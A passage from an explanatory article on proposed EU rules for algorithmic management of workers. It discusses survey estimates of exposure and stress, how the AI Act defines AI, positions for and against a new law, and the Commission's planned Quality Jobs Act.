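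De Micheli and colleagues estimate that exposure could rise from 42.3% to 55.5% of workers in the medium term, and they predict slightly more stress as a result. Even if the association between exposure and stress were entirely causal, this 13.2-point rise would add only about 0.8 percentage points to the share of workers under stress. A stronger argument for regulation is that some practices may be unfair or intrusive even if average stress hardly changes.

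### When management software is not AI

Lawmakers also cannot use the survey figures to work out how many workers the AI Act covers. Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that only carries out rules written by people falls outside this definition. A program that fills shifts by seniority is therefore probably not AI, while one that predicts who will turn up late and assigns shifts accordingly probably is. Both would count as algorithmic management in Eurofound's survey, which uses the phrase "a computer program".

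Eurofound made the same choice in its February 2026 literature review, *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, which includes simpler rule-based applications because they too affect working conditions. De Micheli and colleagues define algorithmic management as the use of AI to automate managers' functions, but estimate it from questions that do not mention AI. Even a system that does use AI can fall outside the employment category, for example if it allocates tasks by location alone and not by workers' behaviour or traits.

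### A new law or better use of existing ones

Supporters of a new law argue that each existing law leaves out something important. The Platform Work Directive covers only platforms, and the AI Act covers only AI. The GDPR mainly gives rights to individuals, while EU safety law has no specific duties on algorithmic scheduling or monitoring. The directive on informing and consulting employees exempts small undertakings and does not clearly require consultation on introducing such software. De Micheli and colleagues compared a non-binding recommendation, amendments to several existing directives and a separate law. They favoured the separate law as the clearest option for companies and the least likely to burden those that do not use algorithmic management.

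A system can comply with data protection rules and still set unreasonable targets, as the labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*. They want collective bargaining over the introduction and design of systems, because workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence. They cite an OECD experiment in which consultation preserved productivity gains and improved job quality, but the experiment involved only three German firms.

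The survey gives some support to this emphasis on early involvement. De Micheli and colleagues checked whether exposed workers did better when their employer had a formal procedure for contesting automated decisions. The procedure made a clear difference only to their ability to take an hour off, not to their stress. This comparison has the same weaknesses as the others, but it suggests that a right to have decisions reviewed afterwards may do little to reduce work pressure.

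Bitkom objects that the EU should first apply and evaluate the laws it already has. When it wrote in December 2025, member states had not yet transposed the Platform Work Directive, and guidelines and standards for the AI Act were still missing. It also warns that Parliament's broad definition would cover digital tools that companies have used for decades. This concern is reasonable, since a simple rota program could fall under the law. But waiting for the AI Act would not help workers whose employers use software that is not AI.

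Parliament accepted some of these objections. It asked for an impact assessment with tests for competitiveness and small firms, and for a proposal that fills remaining gaps without duplicating existing law. In the European Parliament's *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management*, Andrzej Buła, who drafted the resolution, promised that employers would keep "the full right to choose the systems they use" and face no reporting burdens.

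Supporters and opponents of a new EU law can both find support in Eurofound's October report. Eurofound calls common baseline protections essential and asks for transparency about what employers monitor and how they use the data. But it recommends strong enforcement of existing labour and data protection law, and leaves open whether the EU needs a new law.

### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission replied to Parliament on 10 March 2026 without committing to a law on AI at work, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*. It has since been preparing a Quality Jobs Act and opened the second round of consultation with employers and unions in July. Research on working conditions has an obvious place in this procedure, which the AI Act did not go through.

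Aloisi and De Stefano reported on 30 November that Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. The next day, 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters. The European Federation of Building and Woodworkers (EFBWW) listed limits on subcontracting, regulation of labour intermediaries and stronger inspections as the main demands, so algorithms are only one of the issues the law may have to address. Unions were asking the Commission to rework the text even before its publication. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) gave 15 December as the planned publication date.
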